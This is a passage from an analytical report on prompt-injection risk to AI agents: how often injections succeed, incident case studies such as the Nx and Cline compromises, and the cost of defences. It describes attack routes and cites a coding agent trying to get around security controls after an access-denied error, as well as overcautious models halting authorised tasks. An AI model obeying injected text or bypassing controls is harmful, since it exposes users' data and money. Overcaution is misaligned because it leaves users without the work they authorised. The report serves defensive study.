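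GitHub star counts are a poor guide to which servers have these weaknesses. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of problems in its code. Before correction, serious weaknesses affected 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, with no clear trend between them. Among servers of similar size and age, those with more stars had fewer serious weaknesses, but stars, size, age and the other visible details in his model together explained very little of the variation.

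### Why a check at installation isn't enough

Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 40.6% had changed silently at least once: their identifiers stayed the same while their meaning or destination changed, most often through a rewritten description. For 370 servers (4.2%), the registry entry kept its name but pointed to a different host, so an agent that followed the entry would send its requests there instead. The protocol does not alert people who have already installed a server to these changes.

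Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan says, and he did not find any malicious ones. But neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code, perhaps because careless developers were responsible for both.

Waiting before installing a server would avoid some of these changes. Among servers that changed, half first did so on the day they were published and three-quarters did so within a week, but many kept changing after that. Some servers also disappear quickly. Padilla could no longer find 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed three days earlier.

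The registry doesn't record what a server's tools do, so even a careful comparison of its entries can miss an important change. An operator could keep a server's name, host and version number the same while rewriting a tool description that the model will read. The user's original approval would then apply to something they never saw, as happens with browser extensions that become malicious.

Skills can change in the same way if they fetch instructions or code from elsewhere. The skill for Moltbook, the social network for agents, included instructions to check for a new version every few hours and download it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this would let Moltbook's operator send malicious instructions to all 1.5 million of its agents. They found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of confirmed malicious ones linked to outside content that could control an agent. Pandey and colleagues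 found that 99% of skills with listed dependencies left at least one without a fixed version, which exposes the skills to hijacked releases of those packages.

A skill's own list of the tools it may use is no substitute for checking the skill. In at least one major agent, the list only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and doesn't block others. Only 12.7% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues could check had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

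Kraishan recommends that agent software record a server's host and exact package when the user first approves it, and alert the user if either one changes. The software could also save the tool descriptions and compare them each time it connects. A fixed copy of a package or skill that runs locally keeps the same text and code, provided its dependencies are fixed too and it fetches nothing new. A remote server is harder to keep fixed, because its operator can change the code without changing the description. It is safer to give the server only the data and permissions that the current task needs, however trustworthy it looked at installation.

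## How often do hostile instructions succeed, and what do they cost?

Most injections on the open web fail even when an agent reads them. When researchers gave language models injections copied from real pages, the better models followed fewer than one in 100. Attacks written for agents succeed more often, at rates from under 0.1% to over 90% depending on the model and the test. The harm from a successful attack depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do.

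### What the expected harm depends on

Over any period, the expected harm to an agent's user is roughly

hostile instructions met × chance that the agent complies × loss when it does

The rates for web pages, packages and skills only help estimate how many hostile instructions an agent meets. How often it complies depends on the model and the software around it, and the loss depends on the agent's permissions. One page that Unit 42 found contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. An agent logged in to the user's PayPal account could lose the full amount, while one that can only read and summarise pages would just give its user a strange summary if it complied.

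Browser agents are exposed in two of these ways. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or script can carry an attack, and that the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files for the attacker.

The three factors also tend to rise together. Attackers have more reason to target an agent that controls money or secrets, and they will use the wording they think is most likely to work on it. Multiplying averages from separate studies can therefore greatly underestimate the harm to the agents most worth attacking.

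### How models handle injections found on the web

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey the injections the team had collected. They picked 100 distinct injections at random, each from a different page, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The formats were plain text, the page's HTML source, the server's raw response with headers, and a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser renders it. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection and whether it had pointed the injection out.

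| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Small models have up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and large ones have at least 70 billion. The closed models, whose sizes are not public, were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini.

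The page format mattered at least as much as the model's size. Models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text, 1.1% in HTML and in snapshots, and 0.2% in raw responses. On plain text, small models reached 8%. This is probably because most of these injections sit in hidden parts of a page. The source code shows that the text is hidden, but converting the page to plain text removes those signs and makes the injection look like part of the article.

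Some of the apparent resistance came from runs that failed. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model to process, so the model couldn't have followed any instructions on it.

The closed models complied in five of their 800 runs, or about 0.6%. The rates by format imply that all five were on plain text, which puts the closed models' rate for that format at 2.5%. Both rates are imprecise because there were so few cases. Even if the runs were independent, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.5%.

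In six runs, a model recognised the hostile instruction as an injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### One success in 20 million page reads

In the October 2025 crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Combined with the closed models' compliance rate, that gives

1/124,000 × 5/800 ≈ 1/20,000,000

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would follow an injection about once every 54 years, or about once every 14 years if it read every page as plain text. Following one would probably do the user little harm, since most injections on the web are requests for junk such as random numbers.

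This estimate is reasonable for an agent that only summarises random pages. It is of very little use for an agent that can send email or spend money, because the models in the experiment had no tools, and Khodayari and colleagues did not measure whether an injection would affect an agent's later actions. They note that other tasks could make models more or less susceptible.

Attackers also differ in how much effort they make. Most people who put injections on their websites wrote them for any AI that might read the page, and some were joking. Someone who wants a particular company's agent to forward its mail can tailor the text to that agent, send it directly to the agent's inbox and try again if it fails. The agent's chance of encountering a hostile instruction is then close to 100%, whatever the rate on web pages.

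### Attacks written for agents

The best evidence on such attacks comes from deliberate attempts to break the agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in indirect prompt injection against agents that handle material such as emails, documents and code. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan later selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models and made them into a benchmark with 37 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker tries to cause serious harm, such as stealing data, deleting files or making an unauthorised payment.

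Anthropic published results from this benchmark in September 2026 in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust rival model, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other rivals.

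Gray Swan ran these tests itself, which makes the comparison more credible than one run by a developer. However, Anthropic chose which Claude models to report and left out older ones that competitors had attacked directly. It had a fair reason to omit them, because the benchmark is harder on models that its attacks were designed for.

Attackers' success rate against Fable 5.1 depended heavily on the setting. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, in 0.3% when it was coding, and in none when it called tools directly.

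All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still fall for new ones, so it also reports other tests. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios got 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser tests, Anthropic used attacks that had worked against an older Claude model and made ten attempts at each scenario.

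| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browser | 2.6% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

The safeguards scan for injections in what the agent reads, and in the browser test they also block dangerous actions. Anthropic's browser product always scans for injections, so the 2.6% rate doesn't apply to its users.

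Few real attackers could match the conditions that produced the alarming coding figures. Outsiders rarely know a target's setup well enough to train on it, and 200 attempts would give the victim many chances to notice.

The figures also mostly describe Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as too risky in areas such as hacking. The stronger coding attacker succeeded only against Opus 4.8, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter may have diverted the more dangerous ones. An operator who picks a model for its robustness should find out which model will process the hostile text.

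OpenAI's results fall between the extremes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 an automated attacker succeeded in 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. That leaves a success rate of 2.87%, about a quarter lower than in August if the test was the same. TechRepublic notes that the August percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

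### Office work, email and group chats

The newest models do worse on PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. This test hides attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the attacker achieves a goal like data theft or ransomware.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
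| Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The margins of error are around four percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, so their order could be due to chance. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises that its benchmark breaks models that other benchmarks can't, which gives it a reason to choose the most effective attacks. Even so, 10% of the attacks here succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 0.4% of single attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark. Operators can't assume that an attack success rate will hold for a different combination of model, task, attacker and safeguards.

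Email, chat and documents have less recent evidence, but one test came unusually close to real use. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed the personal agent OpenClaw on a server with working Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts, plus a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models from early 2026, and the success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% depending on the model.

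Group chats accounted for a large part of those totals. All 15 attacks in which a stranger in a shared chat addressed the agent directly succeeded against every model. Of the other 154 attacks, three (about 2%) succeeded against the most resistant model and 35 (23%) against the least resistant. Nearly all of those 154 used emails, local files or tutorial-style web posts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the group-chat failures to too much trust in participants whose identity nobody had verified. They also note that some agent software labels outside messages the same way as instructions. Without waiting for a better model, an operator could prevent many of these attacks by letting only named people give the agent orders.

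### Why a low rate per attempt can still be too high

An attacker who fails can usually try again. A single attempt against Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time, but attackers given 15 attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded at least once 6.5% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that figure would be 8.6%. It was lower because scenarios differ, and repeated attempts add little in those where the agent is robust.

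The pattern was much stronger in an older model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered that only to 57.1%. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th, so Opus 4.6 must have been very hard to hijack in some scenarios.

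The same model resisted every attempt in a coding test. Seven months later, the stronger attacker in Anthropic's tests succeeded against newer models at least once in nearly every coding scenario. The tests differ, but a 0% attack success rate depends on how good the attacker was.

A study of small models trained to resist injections found a similar gap. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ready-made attacks worked on these models less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots.

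Suppose one well-made injection reaches an agent every week, and each has the same independent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 5% if that rate is 0.1% per attempt, and about 78% if it is 2.87%. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than those in the tests, so these figures overstate the risk for an ordinary user, but they are more realistic for a company targeted by a capable attacker.

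Attackers can also target many victims at once. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions sent to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate, a message that reached a million agents would hijack about 1,000 of them on average. The actual number could be far higher or close to zero, because agents that run the same model with similar settings tend to react to the same text in the same way. An operator with thousands of identical agents should plan for many to fail together.

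### Two incidents with real victims

In August 2025, attackers published hostile versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, on npm. The install script looked for AI coding agents on the developer's computer, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and started them with an instruction to list files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It switched off the agents' confirmation prompts using the agents' own settings, and it posted what it found on GitHub. The security company Wiz later counted 2,180 affected GitHub accounts.

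The agents accounted for only part of that loss, since the script also stole GitHub credentials without their help. They were useful to the attackers because they could read the developer's files and because one setting turned off every request for approval.

In February 2026, an attacker exploited an agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, an AI coding tool. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands while it read one. Instructions in a report's title gave the attacker initial access to Cline's build system, which the attacker used to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline on npm. The attacker then used the credentials to release a version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

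The damage was modest because OpenClaw is not malware. With the same credentials, the attacker could have sent those users a password stealer. Sorting bug reports requires little more than permission to read and label them. If the agent had been limited to that, a successful injection would have left Cline with some mislabelled reports.

### What a breach costs

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. That figure is too high to use as the loss from every hostile instruction an agent obeys. Multiplying it by the one-in-20-million rate for web pages gives an expected loss of about 30 cents per page, or $300 a day for an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day, which is implausibly high given how few of the injections on those pages try to steal or destroy anything. Averages like this cover breaches that companies noticed and investigated,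 which are presumably much worse than a typical successful injection.

An operator can make a better estimate for a particular agent by listing the worst action that each permission allows, such as a payment up to the account's limit or a leak of every message in the inbox, and estimating the harm each could do. Many of the worst outcomes can't be undone. A bank may reverse a card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final, and no one can take back information that an attacker has stolen.

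### Researchers' demonstrations

Many widely reported attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers that harm no one. They help estimate the possible loss, but not how often attackers cause it. One of the best known involved EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross says it showed that an injection could extract a company's data without any action by the user.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations from about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security found that any extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The extension only had to fake a click on one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, because the assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked. This attack doesn't rely on hostile text to persuade the model, so injection benchmark scores don't measure resistance to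 it.

Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking" mode. In that mode, the assistant reads the user's mail without a request for approval that might alert them.

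## What does an agent lose by ignoring third-party instructions?

An agent that ignored every third-party instruction would be hard to hijack with text, but it would fail many ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks that each depend on a helpful instruction from someone other than the user. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence, and between 0% and 30% with each of the six defences that kept attack success below 5%. Much of this loss comes from how those defences work. Some newer models follow helpful instructions while resisting most hostile ones. A guard that checks actions can also reduce task completion only slightly if the operator grants the permissions the task needs.

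### Steps the user never mentions

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop. The shop requires customers to log in before they pay. The bank then holds the payment because it exceeds $500 and emails the user a one-time code. To finish, the agent has to log in, find the code in the inbox and enter it, although the user mentioned none of these steps. In other AgentDyn tasks, the agent must follow an instruction in an error message to download a project's latest changes before uploading its own, or click a link in an email to accept an invitation.

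The less a user specifies in a request, the more the agent needs third-party text. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests into three types. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" contains everything the agent needs. "Pay the bill in this file" doesn't give the amount or the payee, so the agent has to believe what the file says about them. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" doesn't even say what actions to take, so the agent has to follow the instructions in the list.

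Ignoring outside text can also do damage when the text sets a limit. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report about a coding agent that got an "Access is denied" error. The agent tried to get around the security controls instead of looking for another way to do its task.

### How many projects and websites write instructions for agents

Many software projects now keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) looked for these files in 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found at least one in 26.3% of them. Of the 89 projects with the most stars (GitHub's version of likes), 53 had one. The share is probably lower among less popular projects. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found files that indicate coding agent use in 10% of a broader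 sample of 128,018 projects, though that count is also older.

A typical project's instructions are about 800 words long. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements, about 57 per project. On average, about half of a project's statements were rules. Nearly three-quarters of the projects had rules about building, setting up or releasing the software, and half required the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. The topic figures are rough, because a human reviewer often assigned statements to different topics than the models did.

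Some of this text comes from neither the user nor the project's developers. In 44 projects, a tool for the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that the framework's programming interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. An agent that ignored the warning could write code for an interface that no longer exists.

Whether the rest is third-party text depends on who runs the agent. If the project's developers run it, the instructions come mostly from them and their colleagues. For someone who has just downloaded the project, the same file is third-party text, and the TrapDoor campaign planted hostile files of this kind. The wording often gives the agent little basis for judging the directives, since 74% of them come without a reason.

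An agent that ignores these files can write working code and still break a project's rules for contributors. For example, 27% of the files with rules about how to describe a proposed change require a test plan or other evidence of testing. Zarzycki cites controlled studies that disagree about whether the files make agents more successful, so ignoring the files may not always make an agent less successful.

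Some websites have a similar file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that 11.7% of the sampled addresses returned one. Of the 584,107 files analyzed, 45% mention the Model Context Protocol. Nearly all of these come from the website builder Wix, which adds a line directing agents to a service they can call instead of reading the site's pages.

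Hostile text was very rare in these files. Common Crawl found 102 files with promotional orders, such as always recommending the site's product, and 10 that matched classic injections. Six of those ten were false alarms, one was a security researcher's labelled test, and the other three appear to be jokes or demonstrations, including an order to bark like a dog. Pointers to a service outnumber promotional orders and real injections by about 2,500 to one.

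That ratio isn't a base rate for all instructions to agents, because one company's template accounts for nearly all of the helpful lines and a search for known phrases will have missed some of the hostile ones. An agent that ignored the pointers would usually lose only some time, since it could still read the pages. Still, the files show that people who write for agents are usually trying to guide them rather than attack them.

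### What ten defences cost in AgentDyn

Li and colleagues measured the loss directly. Their benchmark simulates shopping, work on GitHub and everyday jobs such as paying bills, with 20 tasks in each setting. A task takes about seven steps on average, and the agent has about 33 tools. They combined the tasks with 28 attacker goals to create 560 attack cases, and put the injections where an outsider could plausibly place them, such as in a web advertisement.

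The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded. It leaves out the tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, which is a separately trained model and can't be added to GPT-4o or Claude.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
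| None | 53% | 37.8% | 72% | 0.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63% | 31.2% | 70% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 27.6% | 68% | 0.4% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 27.2% | 70% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1.7% | 13% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% | 28% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the 60 tasks counts for 1.7 percentage points, so chance could explain the apparent gains from some defences but not the large losses.

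Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool call, and spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted. Both leave the agent free to act on what it reads, so the agent loses little usefulness. But with these defenses, GPT-4o still followed the malicious instructions in more than a quarter of the attacks.

PIGuard, ProtectAI and PromptGuard2 are separate models that screen tool outputs for injections. PIGuard and ProtectAI could not reliably tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard2 let most of the helpful ones through, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole output, including information the agent needed. With PromptGuard2, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 60% to 21% when tasks included attacks, and GPT-4o was still hijacked about as often as with spotlighting.

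Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools at the start, based on the user's request. In the laptop example, it might remove email, which a purchase doesn't seem to need, and the agent then couldn't read the code the bank emails. CaMeL turns the request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside, which prevents the shop and the bank, as well as an attacker, from adding a step. The agent completed no tasks with CaMeL on any of the 12 models, so the 0% attack success rate is weak evidence of how safe a working agent would be.

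Progent and DRIFT are more flexible. Progent updates the agent's permissions during the task, but with so many tools its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT plans in advance and then checks whether to allow departures from the plan. The agent completed more tasks with DRIFT than with CaMeL's fixed program, though it still depended too heavily on the original plan.

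Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks and obeyed 9.0% of the attacks, one of the better combinations in the study. Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B completed only 10% of the tasks, so the training probably also improved something else, such as the model's use of tools. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much resisting injections reduces task completion.

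Other evidence suggests that such training can make a model worse at completing authorised tasks. *RAISED* (2026) describes a model that could retrieve a verification code and complete a password change its user had authorised. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, even though it had been told to finish the task by itself. This is probably because the training had many examples of instructions in tool outputs that the model should resist and few that it should act on. A different training method, also called RAISED, produced models that completed this task and others like it. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

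### What the newer models change

Li and colleagues focused on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the attack template the study used. Even without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed only 0.9% of the attacks. DRIFT lowered that to 0.2%, but the agent then failed 43 more of every 100 tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 62% of the tasks without a defence but only one of the 60 with DRIFT. GPT-4o completed 18 with DRIFT, so the defence may work badly with GPT-5.1 in particular.

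These figures probably understate how much the defences help, because the attacks were weak. When the researchers wrote attacks for the specific scenarios, the success rate rose to 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1.

An ordinary user could lose less than the table shows, because every task in the benchmark requires a helpful outside instruction and many real tasks don't. Nobody has measured how many real tasks do, but if it were one in ten, and PIGuard affected only those tasks, a fall from 53% to 10% on them would lower the agent's overall success by about four percentage points.

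The researchers also told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask when they met an unexpected step, such as a request for a one-time code. In normal use, an agent could ask, and the user would lose a little time instead of the whole task. Frequent approval prompts cause problems too, but different ones from a failed purchase.

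A careful agent might also reasonably question some of the "helpful" instructions. In one scenario, a friend's email recommends a website that gives discount coupons to people who enter their shopping account's email address. A phishing message could look much the same. In another, a friend asks the user to buy a light bulb and includes her own account name and password. An agent that checked with its user first would fail the test, but it wouldn't necessarily be behaving badly.

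### Why earlier benchmarks missed much of the cost

Many defences looked much better in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. An agent asked to pay a bill in a named file, for example, can decide in advance to read the file and then send the money. A defence that forbids any other step will stop many attacks without affecting that task. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions in outside text, so a defence loses little by removing every instruction it finds.

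The contrast between the benchmarks is clearest for Tool Filter. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowered GPT-4o's success rate without attacks from 83% to 73% in AgentDojo. In AgentDyn, the filter lowered that rate from 53% to 8%.

Some defenses did reduce task success on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report success rates of 54% with CaMeL and 41% with a detector that screened tool outputs. The detector did far more harm on τ-bench, a test of longer customer service conversations, cutting success from 51.7% to 6.9%.

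Some benchmarks have flaws that distort their scores. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent would have failed even if it had ignored the attack. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised GPT-4o's success under attack from 61% to 72%. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%. A third, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

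Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence has a language model rewrite each tool output without the suspicious parts. It blocked every attack in τ-bench without reducing task success, which suggests that an agent loses much less by removing a passage than by rejecting a whole document. However, they didn't test it on tasks like those in AgentDyn, where the agent may need the passage that looks suspicious. Attackers who adapted to the defence also succeeded in 30% of cases in one part of AgentDojo.

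### Guards that check actions

A guard can also check what the agent is about to do instead of deciding which text to trust. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares every proposed tool call with rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the paper's example, a shop's records contain a hidden instruction to charge the cost of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The guard blocks the charge because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed it. The agent then asks the customer and completes the exchange properly.

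With this guard, task success fell much more in one test than in another. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, the success rate went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be chance. In DTap, it fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Those figures include a medical setting in which the guard blocked patient registration, so most later steps failed too. Without that setting, task success still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, while the success rate of indirect injections fell from 15.4% to 4.5%.

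Task success fell in DTap mainly because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change anything, so they couldn't make a booking, place a trade or send an email. In the phone company setting, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, success stayed at 75% and direct attacks by a malicious user fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The result therefore measures what a read-only agent can't do, and is weak evidence of what an agent loses by distrusting outside text. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

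Two guards can stop similar numbers of attacks but differ in how much legitimate work they allow. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers who try to talk a shop's agent into breaking its rules. It compared Tool-Guard, which applies fixed checks to each action, with Policy-Guard, in which a language model reviews the action and the conversation. On average across six models, Tool-Guard reduced the agents' failure rate under attack by 8.4 percentage points and Policy-Guard by 9.4.

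The researchers also scored each agent on whether it both refused the forbidden request and completed similar, permitted ones. Tool-Guard raised that score by an average of 8.6 points, and Policy-Guard by only 2.0. Since the two guards increased refusals of forbidden requests by almost the same amount, Policy-Guard must have caused more failures on permitted tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, Policy-Guard increased refusals but lowered the combined score. The attacker in this test is the user, so the results apply to third-party instructions only by analogy.

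The smallest reported loss comes from Zhao and colleagues, who added a guard to the OpenClaw agent they had attacked through real email and chat accounts. The guard combined a text filter with rules that could allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27% to 0%. In 123 ordinary tasks, the guard blocked one of 899 tool calls and sent eight for review, or about one interruption for every 14 tasks.

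This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the same kinds of attack they then tested. Those rules also didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, so the guard had few chances to interfere. An operator with more sensitive accounts, and therefore more rules, should expect more interruptions. The researchers counted interruptions but didn't compare how many tasks the agent finished with and without the guard.

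### Is the loss unavoidable?

An agent that ignores third-party instructions can't complete some tasks. If a defence fixes every step before the agent reads anything, the agent can't do a task whose next step appears only in an email or an error message. Such tasks can also be hard to protect. When a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, for example, an attacker can add an item worded just like the user's own. *AutoDojo* found that defences work less well on tasks where the user leaves more to outside content.

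But resisting attacks doesn't always require ignoring helpful instructions. In AgentDyn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each completed 72% of the tasks without a defence. Kimi K2.5 obeyed 11.7% of the attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed only 0.9%.

Mavali and colleagues tested the same ability more directly. They took 89 command-line tasks, removed a necessary detail from each request, and put that detail where the agent would naturally look, such as in a README or a code comment. They placed an irrelevant instruction next to it, such as one to create an extra file. An agent that ignored all such text would miss the detail, and one that obeyed all of it would do unnecessary work.

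| Model | Completed the task after seeing the detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

The combined score is the product of the other two. The first column covers only tasks that the model could solve when the user supplied the detail. Claude Opus 4.7 used the details somewhat less than GPT-5.5, though the gap is within the variation between runs, and it was far better at ignoring the irrelevant instructions. The researchers also tried six defences against prompt injection, which suppressed the useful details along with the irrelevant instructions. Those irrelevant instructions were harmless and not deceptive, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can resist a skilled attacker.

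An operator can make the choice easier by letting outside text suggest steps but not authorise them. In the laptop example, the bank's email is a good reason to look for a code and enter it on the bank's own page, because that completes a payment the user requested. A rule about where codes may go can stop the agent from forwarding the code to a support address, even if another email convinces it to try.

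## What happens when a detector screens content that is almost always harmless?

When nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if the detector rarely makes mistakes. For one prompt injection detector, 89% of alarms are correct when one input in ten is an injection, but only 7% are correct when one in 1,000 is. An operator who stops the task at every alarm will mostly stop harmless work. A high share of false alarms is much easier to accept if an alarm only triggers a quick second check.

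### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an alarm should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of one in 1,000, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

A detector's likelihood ratio is the share of hostile items it flags divided by the share of harmless items it flags. If a detector flags 90% of injections and 1% of harmless text, the ratio is 90, so an alarm multiplies the odds that the item is hostile by 90. Odds of *x* to 1 correspond to a probability of *x* / (1 + *x*).

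In computer security, the argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by the likelihood ratio, 99, which raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:101. Someone who tests positive therefore still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

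Axelsson then imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each, so only two records in 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be true if the detector caught only 70% of them. The false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate, because at one false positive in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true even if the detector caught every sign of an intrusion. Axelsson expected that staff would soon ignore all the alarms in that case.

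Because almost all records in this network are harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99.998% of them. A claim that nearly everything a scanner passed was harmless is therefore weak evidence that the scanner works.

### From one injection in ten to one in 1,000

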